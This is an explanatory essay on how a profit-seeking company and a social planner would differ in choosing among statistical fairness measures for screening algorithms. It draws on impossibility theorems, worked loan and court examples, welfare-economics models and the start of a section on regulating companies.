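# How Companies and Social Planners Differ in Choosing What Counts as a Fair Algorithm

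## The two designers and the fairness measures they choose between

A screening algorithm estimates something nobody yet knows about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, so that an institution can act on the estimate. Lenders and employers use these algorithms widely, and governments increasingly use them to help decide whom to hold before trial, which reports of child maltreatment to follow up, and who is eligible for welfare. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and they can be wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another. Researchers have therefore proposed mathematical measures of fairness between groups. An algorithm can usually meet some of these measures only by failing others, so whoever builds it has to choose among them.

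Much of the technical literature barely addresses whether a company would choose a different fairness measure from someone whose only aim was everybody's welfare. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, complained that researchers often overlook incentives and assume that an algorithm's designer shares society's preferences.

### Company, planner and public body

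A corporate creator is a company that builds an algorithm to sell or to use in its own business, and is accountable for its profits. A social planner is an imagined decision-maker in welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by how well off they leave people. The planner maximises the welfare of everyone affected, as measured by a social welfare function, a formula that adds up people's outcomes and may give some groups' gains more weight than others'. A public body is a real agency, city, court or regulator.

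*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three decision makers by their goals. A benevolent planner may aim at justice or social welfare, a bank may aim at profit, and a criminal justice agency may want both to detain fewer people before trial and to protect public safety. The paper adds that more data will not reconcile goals that really differ, and that a person who rejects a system's goal will reject the system whichever fairness measure it meets.

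Other writers merge the planner with the public body. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) models a lender that seeks profit, the applicants it judges, and a third party described as a regulator or social planner. This causes no problem inside a model, where the regulator has whatever objective the modeller writes down. Outside the model, the difference matters a good deal. A planner pursues welfare by definition, but a court or a benefits office has a budget, a legal mandate and politicians to answer to, and it may attend to only part of what happens to people. For instance, pretrial tools typically predict arrest and failure to appear in court, whereas a human judge may also consider whether the defendant has someone to care for. So a theorem about what a planner would choose is no evidence that a city's algorithm is fair, and a bad city algorithm does not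 refute the theorem. Public bodies also buy software from companies, in which case a profit motive and a public mandate both affect the same system.

### From data to decision

A screening algorithm has four parts, and a builder makes choices in each.

The data are records of people the institution dealt with in the past, who are seldom a fair sample of the people it will deal with next. A bank can observe repayment only for people it lent to, and a court can observe missed hearings only for people it released. Records can also understate one group's merits. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that borrowed and repaid informally, so their repayments never reached a credit file.

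The target is the quantity the algorithm learns to predict. Rambachan and colleagues distinguish the outcome of interest, such as how productive a job applicant would be, from the measured outcome in the records, such as past performance reviews. The builder has to train the algorithm on the measured outcome and hope it tracks the outcome of interest.

The prediction is usually a score that estimates the probability that a person has the target outcome. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Kannan, 2023) gives a simplified loan example that multiplies income by five, adds assets, and subtracts liabilities and the loan amount. The builder picks the form of the rule, and the training procedure finds the weights, such as the multiplier of five, from the data.

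The decision rule turns the score into an action, usually by applying a threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender g, a default loses it l, and an applicant will repay with probability p. The expected return is pg − (1 − p)l, which is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, study a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For that lender, a default loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a repaid loan earns. Anyone who also counted the loan's effect on the borrower would use different values for g and l, and so would set a different threshold for the same prediction.

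### Four measures of fairness

The fairness measures use three variables. Let Y = 1 if a person has the target outcome and Y = 0 if not. Let D = 1 if the institution selects the person and D = 0 if not, and let G be the person's group, 1 or 2. Then P(Y = 1 | D = 1) is the share of selected people who have the outcome. Selection can be a benefit, as with a loan, or a burden, as when a court flags a defendant as high risk.

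Predictive parity holds if, among the people selected, the same share in each group turns out to have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 2)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. A lender meets predictive parity if its borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. Calibration is the corresponding property of a score. Of the people in each group who score 80%, for example, 80% should have the outcome. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score may still fail predictive parity at a particular threshold, because one group's members may cluster just above the threshold and the other's well above it.

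Equal error rates, also known as equalised odds, require both kinds of mistake to be equally common in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = 2)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = 2)

The first line concerns the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people without the outcome whom the institution selects. The second concerns the false negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the outcome whom it does not select.

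Equal opportunity keeps only the requirement about people who have the outcome. If the outcome is repayment, the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants must get a loan:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, leave the outcome out altogether:

P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2)

These formulas reflect the standpoints of different parties. Mitchell and colleagues associate predictive parity with the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not the outcome when deciding. They associate equal error rates with the people judged, because under that measure people who in fact behave alike have the same chance of a wrong prediction, whatever their group.

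Equal selection rates are the most disputed of the four. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet them by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, in matching proportions. They also object that the measure would forbid even a perfect predictor if the groups repay at different rates. The argument for equal selection rates is that equal error rates depend on reliable knowledge of the true outcome. Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that this knowledge is not always available. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a measure that treats arrest as the true outcome repeats that error, whereas a comparison of selection rates does not.

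### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. Take a group of N people with base rate b. Of these, bN have the outcome, and the institution correctly selects bN(1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly selects (1 − b)N × FPR of the others. By the definition of PPV, wrong selections stand to correct ones as 1 − PPV stands to PPV. Equating the two ratios and solving for FPR gives an identity that Chouldechova uses to prove the conflict:

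FPR = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula holds regardless of how the builder made the predictions. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so any difference in b produces a difference in the false positive rate.

Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to miss their hearing, and it screens 600 people from each of two groups. Half of group 1 and 30% of group 2 will miss their hearing. In both groups, the tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3.

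| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will miss the hearing | 300 | 180 |
| Correct flags among them | 210 | 126 |
| People who will attend | 300 | 420 |
| Wrong flags among them | 140 | 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |
| Share of the group with a flag | 58% | 35% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity and, in the formal sense, equal opportunity. It fails the other two measures by a wide margin. A defendant who would have turned up is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in the other group. Changing the threshold does not help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score with the same two base rates, and the gap in error rates persists across the whole range of thresholds.

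The court could lower group 1's false positive rate to 20%, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If it removes 80 of the wrong flags and keeps all the correct ones, 210 of the remaining 270 flags are correct. A flagged person then has a 78% chance of missing the hearing in group 1 and a 60% chance in group 2, and a judge who knew this would have reason to treat flagged people differently by group. If the court instead keeps PPV at 0.6, it can flag only 150 people in group 1, 90 of them correctly. It then fails to flag 70% of the people in group 1 who will miss their hearing, compared with 30% in group 2.

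Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Their proof covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges. This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, whose critics pointed to unequal error rates and whose maker pointed to predictive parity. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the problem to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They show that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of calibration, equal error rates at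 every threshold and equal selection rates at every threshold. The constraint is slightly looser for single yes-or-no decisions, as in the court example. They also prove that, as long as the groups' data differ, a system that passes every test on a finite checklist will fail some test that is not on it.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. When they allowed gaps of up to five percentage points in FPR, FNR and PPV, they found a dense set of workable combinations where base rates differed by less than 20 points. This is encouraging, but it depends on accuracy. The court example is at the edge of their range, and a five-point allowance is not enough there. Even if group 1's PPV rises to 0.65 and its FNR to 0.35, its FPR is still 35%, compared with 20% for the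 other group. Their tests on real data also searched for suitable selections with the outcomes already known, so they show that a nearly fair selection exists but don't provide a method for finding it in advance.

Better prediction does help. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) considers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. For these scores, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance in errors between groups equals a "total unfairness budget". The budget is the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%, this difference is about 0.21 whatever the algorithm. Only greater accuracy therefore shrinks the budget, and a fix that leaves accuracy unchanged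 moves unfairness from one measure to another. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so a small total need not mean small gaps.

A more radical solution is to change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, suppose that people decide how to behave based on how an institution will classify them. The institution can then adjust penalties and rewards so that both groups behave alike, which makes predictive parity and equal error rates compatible. But it may have to attach a heavier penalty to the same decision for one group than for the other, which many people would consider more unfair than the original disparity.

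None of these results ranks the measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sensibly suggests equal false negative rates for a medical test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is a person locked up who would not have offended. These suggestions depend on a judgment about which harm is worse, which the mathematics does not provide. Kannan thinks algorithm designers, policy makers and society at large should choose the measure together. Where they have not done so, the builder's own goals can determine the choice.

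### Where the builder's goals enter

A builder's goals can affect the target, the fairness measure and how much the builder will give up to meet that measure. A builder may be generous on one of these and not on another, so they are worth considering separately.

Designers choose the target first, and it is probably the easiest choice to overlook. All the measures above except equal selection rates compare groups on Y, so using them assumes that Y is the right thing to predict. An organisation that cares about its medical spending may train an algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, while someone concerned with patients would want it to predict their health. The algorithm trained on cost could have exactly equal error rates across groups when predicting cost and still direct help away from the sicker group.

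A planner may want none of the four fairness measures, so the choice is not always between predictive parity for the company and one of the other three for the planner. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) imagine a clinic that knows only which of two groups each patient belongs to. Most of one group need a treatment and most of the other do not. A designer who maximises welfare and dislikes inequality between the groups treats everyone in the first group and no one in the second, because that gives each group its best chance of the right decision. Each of the standard statistical constraints they examine, including equal error rates and equal selection rates, would force the clinic to treat both groups at the same rate. The example is deliberately extreme, and the two approaches agree for other populations, but it shows that satisfying a statistical measure and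 promoting welfare are different kinds of goal.

Adopting a fairness measure can mean giving up some of the builder's other aims. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes a trade-off between two outcomes of every decision system: how far it achieves the decision-maker's goals and how unfair it is to the groups concerned. Hardt and colleagues calculated the effect on profit for their lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and comparing four racial groups. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equal error rates 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Of these four, a lender that looked only at profit would prefer the single threshold. The percentages are illustrative, though, because they are based on defaults on any of a person's accounts, which are far more common than defaults on a particular new loan.

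The cost of fairness also depends on how one defines it. In a German credit dataset, Gupta and colleagues could maximize the worse-off group's welfare while the lender kept about 98% of its maximum return, but completely closing the welfare gap between the groups took the lender below 75%. They assigned the gains and losses to lender and borrowers themselves, so these numbers too are better evidence of the shape of the trade-off than of its size. A company and a planner could agree on the fairness measure but disagree about whether it is worth the lost return.

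Economic models can show what a designer with a stated goal would choose, and experiments can show whether people change what they call fair when they are put in the position of a company or an agency. Interviews and published principles record what designers say they do, while deployed systems and statistical audits give evidence of what they did. Court rulings and settlements show choices that designers made only once someone could force them to.

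## What a profit-seeking company and a social planner would each choose in theory

### A loan example

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 70% chance. In group B, 20 have a 90% chance and 80 have a 70% chance. The lender gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 40 when a borrower defaults, so it breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 40/(10 + 40), or 80%. On average, it gains 5 from lending to an applicant with a 90% chance (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40) and loses 5 from lending to one with a 70% chance. A company that wants only profit therefore lends to the 70 applicants with a 90% chance and turns down the other 130.

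A social planner also counts the loan's effect on the borrower. Suppose a borrower who repays is 15 better off and one who defaults is 15 worse off. For lender and borrower together, a repaid loan is then worth 25 and a default costs 55, which lowers the break-even chance of repayment to 55/80, or about 69%. Lending to applicants with a 70% chance of repaying is now just worthwhile, since each gains 6 on average and the lender loses 5, so the planner lends to everyone.

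| | Company | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 50 | 100 |
| Loans to group B | 20 | 100 |
| Share of borrowers who repay, A and B | 90% and 90% | 80% and 74% |
| Share of repayers who get a loan, A and B | 56% and 24% | 100% and 100% |
| Lender's expected profit | 350 | −300 |
| Borrowers' expected gain | 840 | 1,620 |
| Total | 1,190 | 1,320 |

The company's choice meets predictive parity because 90% of its borrowers in each group repay. It fails equal opportunity because 45 of the 80 people in group A who would repay get a loan, compared with 18 of the 74 in group B. The planner's choice meets equal opportunity but fails predictive parity.

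The planner and the company chose differently only because the planner counted the borrowers' gains and losses and the company did not. Both used the same predictions. The planner valued a gain to someone in group B exactly as much as a gain to someone in group A, and the company had no prejudice against either group.

The planner met equal opportunity without aiming to, because it refused nobody, and it met equal error rates and equal selection rates for the same reason. A planner who had to break even could afford loans to only 70 of the 130 weaker applicants. If it chose them at random, about 80% of group A's repayers and 65% of group B's would get a loan, and it would fail both equal opportunity and predictive parity. If a default cost the borrower more than about 18 instead of 15, the original planner would also turn down the 70% applicants and make all the same decisions as the company.

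### Adding group weights

Many people would want a planner to care more about gains to a disadvantaged group. Rambachan and colleagues build this into a social welfare function for screening decisions. Let θ(g, x) be the average outcome, such as repayment or productivity, of people in group g with characteristics x. Let P(g, x) be their share of the population, and t(g, x) the probability that the planner selects them. The planner maximises

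Σ ψ_g × θ(g, x) × t(g, x) × P(g, x)

where the sum runs over every combination of group and characteristics, and ψ_g is the welfare weight on group g. The planner can select only a fixed fraction of the population. The solution is to rank people by ψ_g × θ(g, x) and select from the top until the places run out. This amounts to a separate threshold for each group, with a lower one for the group that has the higher weight.

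In the loan example, suppose there is money for 100 loans and the planner values only repayments. With equal weights, the 70 stronger applicants get loans and the planner is indifferent about which of the others get the remaining 30. If group B's weight is 1.2 and group A's is 1, an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying counts as 0.84 in group B and 0.70 in group A, so all 30 remaining loans go to group B. A fairly modest further increase in group B's weight, to just above 9/7 (about 1.29), gives it all 100 loans, because its 70% applicants then outrank even group A's 90% applicants. Expected repayments fall from 84 to 74.

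The predictions of 90% and 70% stayed the same throughout. Rambachan and colleagues prove that this holds in general and call the result equity irrelevance. The planner's preference for equity changes the decision rule but not the predictor. The planner first estimates each person's outcome as accurately as the data allow, and applies the welfare weights only when deciding what to do with the estimate. A planner who cares about group B has no reason to want a worse estimate of who in group B will repay. So the planner gives the algorithm every available characteristic, including group membership, and puts no fairness constraint on its training.

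The result holds even when the data are biased. Suppose a company's performance reviews understate the productivity of its female staff. The planner would still train an algorithm to predict reviews as accurately as possible, then correct the predictions using its beliefs about how reviews relate to productivity. It would ignore the reviews only if it believed they carried no information about productivity. This demands a lot of the planner, which needs some belief about the size of the bias to correct for it.

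In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) reached an earlier version of the result by comparing two planners who admit students to college. The efficient planner cares only about how well the admitted students will perform, while the equitable planner also cares about how many of them come from a disadvantaged group. The two should use the same predictor but may use different thresholds. In an empirical example, adding variables such as race to the predictor increased both equity and efficiency. This can happen because the same record may mean different things in different groups. If one group has had less coaching for a test, a given score indicates greater ability in that group, and a predictor that does not use group membership will underrate its members.

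A company that wants to admit or hire the best performers faces the same problem as the efficient planner. Equity irrelevance therefore implies that if a company and a planner want to predict the same outcome, they should build the same predictor and can disagree only about thresholds, as in the loan example.

The company and the planner may not want to predict the same outcome. Rambachan and colleagues assume a consensus on the outcome but acknowledge that it is often missing, since people disagree about what makes a good employee or whether bail decisions should depend only on misconduct before trial. A companion paper, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), discusses an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The designers may have chosen cost for convenience. Cost may also have been the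 right target for hospitals and insurers that maximise profit, but the wrong one for a society that cares about health. In that case, the company and the planner would build different predictors, and no adjustment of thresholds by group would fully make up for the difference.

### If prediction were perfect

In the loan example, better prediction helps everyone. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it would lend to the 80 repayers in group A and the 74 in group B, and earn 1,540. The planner would lend to the same 154 people, since both lender and borrower gain from a repaid loan and lose from a default. All borrowers would repay and all repayers would get a loan, which would satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity. The company and the planner disagreed only because they could not tell which of the 70% applicants would repay and had different views on how much risk was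 worth taking.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, draw a more critical conclusion from the same fact. They consider a decision-maker who selects people to maximise the average of D × (M − c), where D is 1 for the people selected and 0 for everyone else, M is a person's "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, and c is the cost of selecting someone. For an employer, M is productivity and c is the wage. In their Observation 1, the decision-maker can predict M perfectly and maximises its objective without constraints, and M, like D, is either 0 or 1. The decision-maker then selects exactly the people with M = 1, so predictive parity holds automatically because everyone selected in either group has merit.

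They object that predictive parity takes the objective of the algorithm's owner as the standard of fairness. An employer with perfect information who pursued only profit would be fair by definition, however unequal the results and whatever the reason for the groups' difference in productivity. They state a similar result for the error-rate measures. The criticism does not apply to equal selection rates, because that measure does not refer to merit.

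An example from Kasy and Abebe shows that predictive parity can improve while applicants' welfare falls. Suppose that 80% of one group and 60% of another are productive, and that the wage is half of what a productive worker produces. An employer that sees only an applicant's group hires everyone, because the average member of either group produces more than the wage. This violates predictive parity, since 80% of the hires from one group are productive and only 60% from the other. If the employer could identify the productive applicants, it would hire only them, and predictive parity would hold at 100% in each group. But 20% of the first group and 40% of the second would lose their jobs. Kasy and Abebe's welfare measure leaves out the employer's savings, so the example shows a loss to applicants but not necessarily to society as a whole. The loan example came out differently because a borrower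 who will default is better off without the loan, whereas an unproductive applicant still wants the job.

They also tried the idea on COMPAS risk scores, flagging defendants who scored above 4. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. One lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' scores by a point, and the other predicted reoffending perfectly.

| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
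|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who reoffended, Black and white | 67% and 55% | 64% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Estimated average days in jail, Black and white | 49 and 37 | 53 and 29 | 66 and 43 |
| Interquartile range of days in jail | 24 | 25 | 60 |

Perfect prediction eliminated the gap in predictive parity but left the racial gap in jail time at about 23 days, as it was under the actual scores. It also more than doubled the spread in jail time between individuals. The jail times are estimates that assume the data can reveal how judges' decisions depended on the score and the recorded characteristics, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

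When prediction is imperfect, a company that maximises profit may fail predictive parity even if it isn't prejudiced. Suppose half of group A's 50 stronger applicants had a 98% chance of repaying instead of 90%. The lender would approve the same people as before, using the same threshold for everyone, but 94% of its borrowers in group A would repay, compared with 90% in group B. This happens because the threshold determines the riskiest borrower the lender will accept, while predictive parity compares average repayment among all accepted borrowers. The match between profit and predictive parity in the loan example therefore depends on there being only two kinds of applicant. More generally, a company tends to apply the same break-even point to everyone.

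### Why a statistical constraint is not a substitute for welfare

A company could try to act more like a planner by maximising its own objective subject to a fairness constraint. Liang and Lu prove that this cannot always reproduce a planner's choices. Their planner imagines not knowing which group it will belong to, and maximises

Σ p_g × φ(U_g)

where p_g is group g's share of the population and U_g is its average utility. The function φ is increasing and concave, which means that it rises more slowly as utility grows. If φ is a straight line, the planner cares only about the total. The more sharply φ bends, the more the planner minds the risk of landing in the worse-off group, and so the more it dislikes inequality.

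In their clinic example, requiring equal error rates makes decisions less accurate on average. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first group need the treatment but only 20% of the second do. The planner would treat only the first group, which gives every patient an 80% chance of the right decision. Under equal error rates, the clinic has to treat both groups at the same rate. If it treats everyone, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second get the right decision. If it treats half of each group, chosen at random, 50% of each get the right decision. The average across the two groups is 50% at any treatment rate. A planner who dislikes inequality prefers 50% for both groups to 80% for one and 20% for the other, but prefers 80% for both to either of these. Loosening the constraint makes little difference, because any limit on the gap in error rates still rules out the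 planner's choice unless the constraint is removed entirely.

Liang and Lu extend this example to a general proof. It covers any planner of this kind who thinks that some people are better off treated and others untreated, and any designer who maximises accuracy subject to equal error rates, false positive rates, false negative rates or selection rates. For each such pair, they construct a population like the clinic's, with majorities large enough that the planner wants to treat one whole group and none of the other. That choice would violate all four constraints, so the two designers must choose differently for that population. If 80% of both groups needed the treatment, though, both designers could treat everyone.

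The theorem rules out the idea that a company becomes a welfare maximiser by adopting one of these measures. But it does not show that companies and planners disagree. Neither designer in it is a company, and predictive parity is not among the constraints. A company that was paid for correct decisions and faced no constraint would treat exactly the same patients as the planner.

In the loan example, suppose the lender must meet equal opportunity but is otherwise free to maximise profit. It has to close a gap of 32 percentage points between the shares of repayers who get loans in the two groups. Each point costs about 5.3 in profit if the lender lends to more of group B, since the new borrowers are all 70% applicants, but only about 4.4 if it turns away good applicants in group A. The lender therefore keeps about 22 of its 50 customers in group A and turns the other 28 away at random. Nobody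 in group B gets an extra loan. Profit falls from 350 to 208 and total welfare from 1,190 to about 708. The planner met the same measure by lending to everyone, so we can tell very little about how people will fare from equal opportunity alone.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that this kind of harm can arise generally. They study a support vector machine, a standard method that separates accepted from rejected people with a boundary, under a rule that limits the gap between groups. They measure a group's welfare by how many of its members get the favourable decision. Whenever the rule affects the result, there is a way to tighten it that leaves no group better off and may leave one worse off. In some cases a tighter rule makes both groups worse off. A particular system may not be one of these cases, but a regulator cannot assume that a smaller gap is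 an improvement.

In the lender's case the people harmed were in the better-off group, but a constraint can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), a survey and proposal on welfare-based fairness, reports that Liu and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to people after the decision and found that fairness constraints do not guarantee long-term improvement for the groups they target. Rambachan and colleagues report that in the same study equal selection rates could even lower a disadvantaged group's average predicted outcome. Loans can have this effect because a default harms the borrower. If group B's weaker applicants had a 40% chance of repaying instead of 70%, each would lose 3 on average from getting a loan. A lender that approved 30 of them to equalise selection rates would leave them 90 worse off in total.

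People may also respond to the rule itself. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, model applicants who decide whether to put effort into becoming qualified, and a firm that accepts those with a high enough score. The reward for effort is the value of being accepted multiplied by the difference between the acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified applicants. Equal error rates make both acceptance rates the same across groups, so every group has the same incentive to make an effort. Neither ignoring group membership nor equalizing selection rates ensures this. A group that expects rejection may rationally make less effort, which then confirms the firm's low expectations.

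Yet when Komiyama and Shimao applied the model to real data, all three policies tended to reduce the combined welfare of the firm and the applicants, compared with leaving the firm alone. Equal error rates reduced it the most. Of these four options, a planner who cared only about total welfare would choose to leave the firm alone. One who gave enough weight to equality between the groups might choose equal error rates and accept the loss.

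Some planners would even accept higher error rates for everyone in exchange for a smaller gap between groups. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when this could make sense. They call the data group-balanced if each group's own best algorithm is more accurate for that group than for the other, and group-skewed if not. For example, if hospitals keep better records on rich patients than on poor ones, even the best algorithm for poor patients might be more accurate for rich ones. With group-balanced data, no concern for fairness can justify raising both groups' errors, because some other algorithm would be at least as fair and more accurate. With group-skewed data, a planner who cares enough about the gap might be justified in raising both. Of two healthcare datasets they examined, one was group-skewed and the other was borderline. The planner's choice therefore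 depends on the planner's values as well as the data, so welfare economics does not give a single answer to compare with the company's.

### Trading profit against welfare

So far the company has counted only profit and the planner has counted everyone's gains equally or with group weights. A real decision-maker might be somewhere in between. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person two scores, the profit p from selecting them and the resulting change in welfare w. The decision-maker selects a person if

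(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

where α is the importance of welfare relative to profit, from 0 to 1. Varying α traces out a frontier, the set of policies for which nobody can increase profit and welfare at the same time.

In the loan example, let w be the borrower's average gain. A 70% applicant has p = −5 and w = 6, so the decision-maker approves the loan once α reaches 5/11, or about 0.45. The company has α = 0 and rejects the applicant, while the planner who counts lender and borrower equally has α = 0.5 and approves. A company that gave its borrowers considerable weight, with α = 0.4, would still make the same loans as one that gave them none.

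With many kinds of people the frontier is smoother, and Rolf and colleagues prove that it has diminishing returns, so the first sacrifices of profit produce more welfare per unit than later ones. They illustrated this with 39,817 YouTube videos, measuring profit by views and quality by an algorithm's estimate of whether a video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy that maximised engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further along the frontier, at α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% meant giving up 5.2% of engagement. A slightly public-spirited company may therefore be able to do considerable good while giving up little profit. The loan example is less encouraging, because every extra loan there costs the lender the same 5.

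The YouTube figures are clearly limited, because views are a crude measure of profit and avoiding conspiracy theories is only one part of a video's social value. Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked the frontier against 541 hand-labelled videos, but the quality score had been trained on those same videos.

Companies can usually measure their profits much better than they can measure anyone's welfare. Rolf and colleagues tested how much this matters using data on abalone, a shellfish. Profit depended on the animals' meat and shell, and welfare depended on harvesting older animals. An algorithm trained on 33 animals produced a useful trade-off between profit and welfare. One trained on 16 predicted welfare so badly that giving any weight to its welfare scores made welfare worse.

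Using the same framework, Rolf and colleagues show that a company which maximises profit while limiting the gap in selection rates behaves as if it were pursuing both profit and welfare. In this definition of welfare, selecting someone from the disadvantaged group is a benefit and selecting someone from the advantaged group is a harm. This helps to explain why a constrained lender can end up turning away good borrowers from the advantaged group, even though few planners would regard lending to them as a harm in itself. Other researchers reason in reverse, inferring from a company's decisions whose welfare it implicitly values.

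### The argument that profit already favours reducing bias

Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, are much more optimistic about companies. They argue that a company has ordinary commercial reasons to reduce bias, even without fines, lawsuits or bad publicity. They use the economist Gary Becker's definition, under which a decision-maker is biased if the least qualified people it accepts from different groups are not equally productive. An employer that dislikes hiring women will demand more of them, so its weakest female recruit will be better than its weakest male recruit. It therefore turns down women who would have been worth more to it than some of the men it hired. Bias in this sense costs the company money, and so does a biased prediction that leads to the same mistake.

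On this view, companies fail to remove bias mainly because they don't know about it, lack the expertise or cannot get suitable data. If regulators, vendors and activists make bias easy to remove, companies will remove it. Technology that reduces bias could even have a commercial market, whether or not anyone sells it under that name. Competition also helps, because a company that keeps choosing worse candidates may lose out to one that does not. However, Cowgill and Tucker note that many economists think government action is still necessary to eliminate discrimination.

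A company that has paid for the first version of an algorithm has more reason to keep improving it than it had to start. Most of the cost comes at the beginning, when the company has to collect data, hire engineers and change how it works, and later improvements are comparatively cheap. This is one reply to the worry that a company will stop once its algorithm is slightly less biased than its human staff.

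Some evidence supports them. In Cowgill's field experiment at one employer, a hiring algorithm trained on past decisions increased the hiring of several groups that the firm had under-recruited. Cowgill and Tucker also describe a study of lending by Dobbie and colleagues, who found that loan examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants. In a simulation, an algorithm could eliminate this bias while raising profits. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* adds a reason why an algorithm may not inherit bias from its data. If past decision-makers held one group to a higher standard, the members they accepted will have done unusually well, and an algorithm trained on the results will learn to favour that group.

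The loan example supports the central claim. Suppose the lender refused group B's 20 stronger applicants, either out of prejudice or because its predictor wrongly rated them as weak. Its profit would fall from 350 to 250. A lender that cared only about money would want to correct this, and doing so would raise the share of group B's repayers who get a loan from zero to 24%. The profit motive would lead the lender to approve the 18 repayers among those 20 applicants, which a planner would want too.

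After that it achieves nothing more. The weakest borrower in each group now has a 90% chance of repaying, so the lender passes Becker's test, but 56% of group A's repayers get a loan compared with 24% of group B's. Closing that gap would cost the lender at least 142, and the cheapest way to do it would help nobody. Cowgill and Tucker likewise write that "although bias-reduction is profitable, other conceptions of fairness are not". They mention one partial exception, a model in which reserving an interview slot for a minority candidate can increase profit. They also cite a mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues in which better prediction extended credit to slightly more borrowers but widened the gap in interest rates between white and non-white borrowers. A lender whose predictions were accurate would still pass Becker's test despite the wider gap.

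The profit motive does not always lead a company to make accurate predictions. A lender that wrongly believes some applicants are bad risks never lends to them, so it never sees the repayments that would correct its belief. Cowgill and Tucker recognise that such beliefs can persist, and recommend experiments to test them. They also warn that human bias is harder to detect than an algorithm's, so a company that fears penalties may prefer to leave decisions to its staff. And a company profits from accuracy only about the quantity it wants to predict, which may be medical costs rather than health.

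From a planner's point of view, companies may also invest too little in accuracy. In the loan example, knowing exactly who would repay would raise the lender's profit from 350 to 1,540, a gain of 1,190, and the planner's total from 1,320 to 3,850, a gain of 2,530. If this information cost 2,000, the planner would buy it and the lender would not.

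## Models of regulating a company whose goals differ from society's

A social planner who builds an algorithm can put its own values into the decision rule. In most markets, though, a company builds the algorithm, and a regulator can influence it only through rules, inspections or penalties. Economists call this a second-best problem because the regulator has to work through a company that may have different goals and that knows more about the algorithm.

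### Prejudice the regulator cannot see

Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator that oversees a market of companies, each of which can accept a fixed share of its applicants. Some companies are prejudiced, meaning they count the output of people from the disadvantaged group at less than its full value. The other companies and the regulator count everyone's output equally. The regulator doesn't know which companies are prejudiced or which characteristics predict success at each company. Its only tool is a list of the characteristics that companies may use, and the same list applies to all of them.

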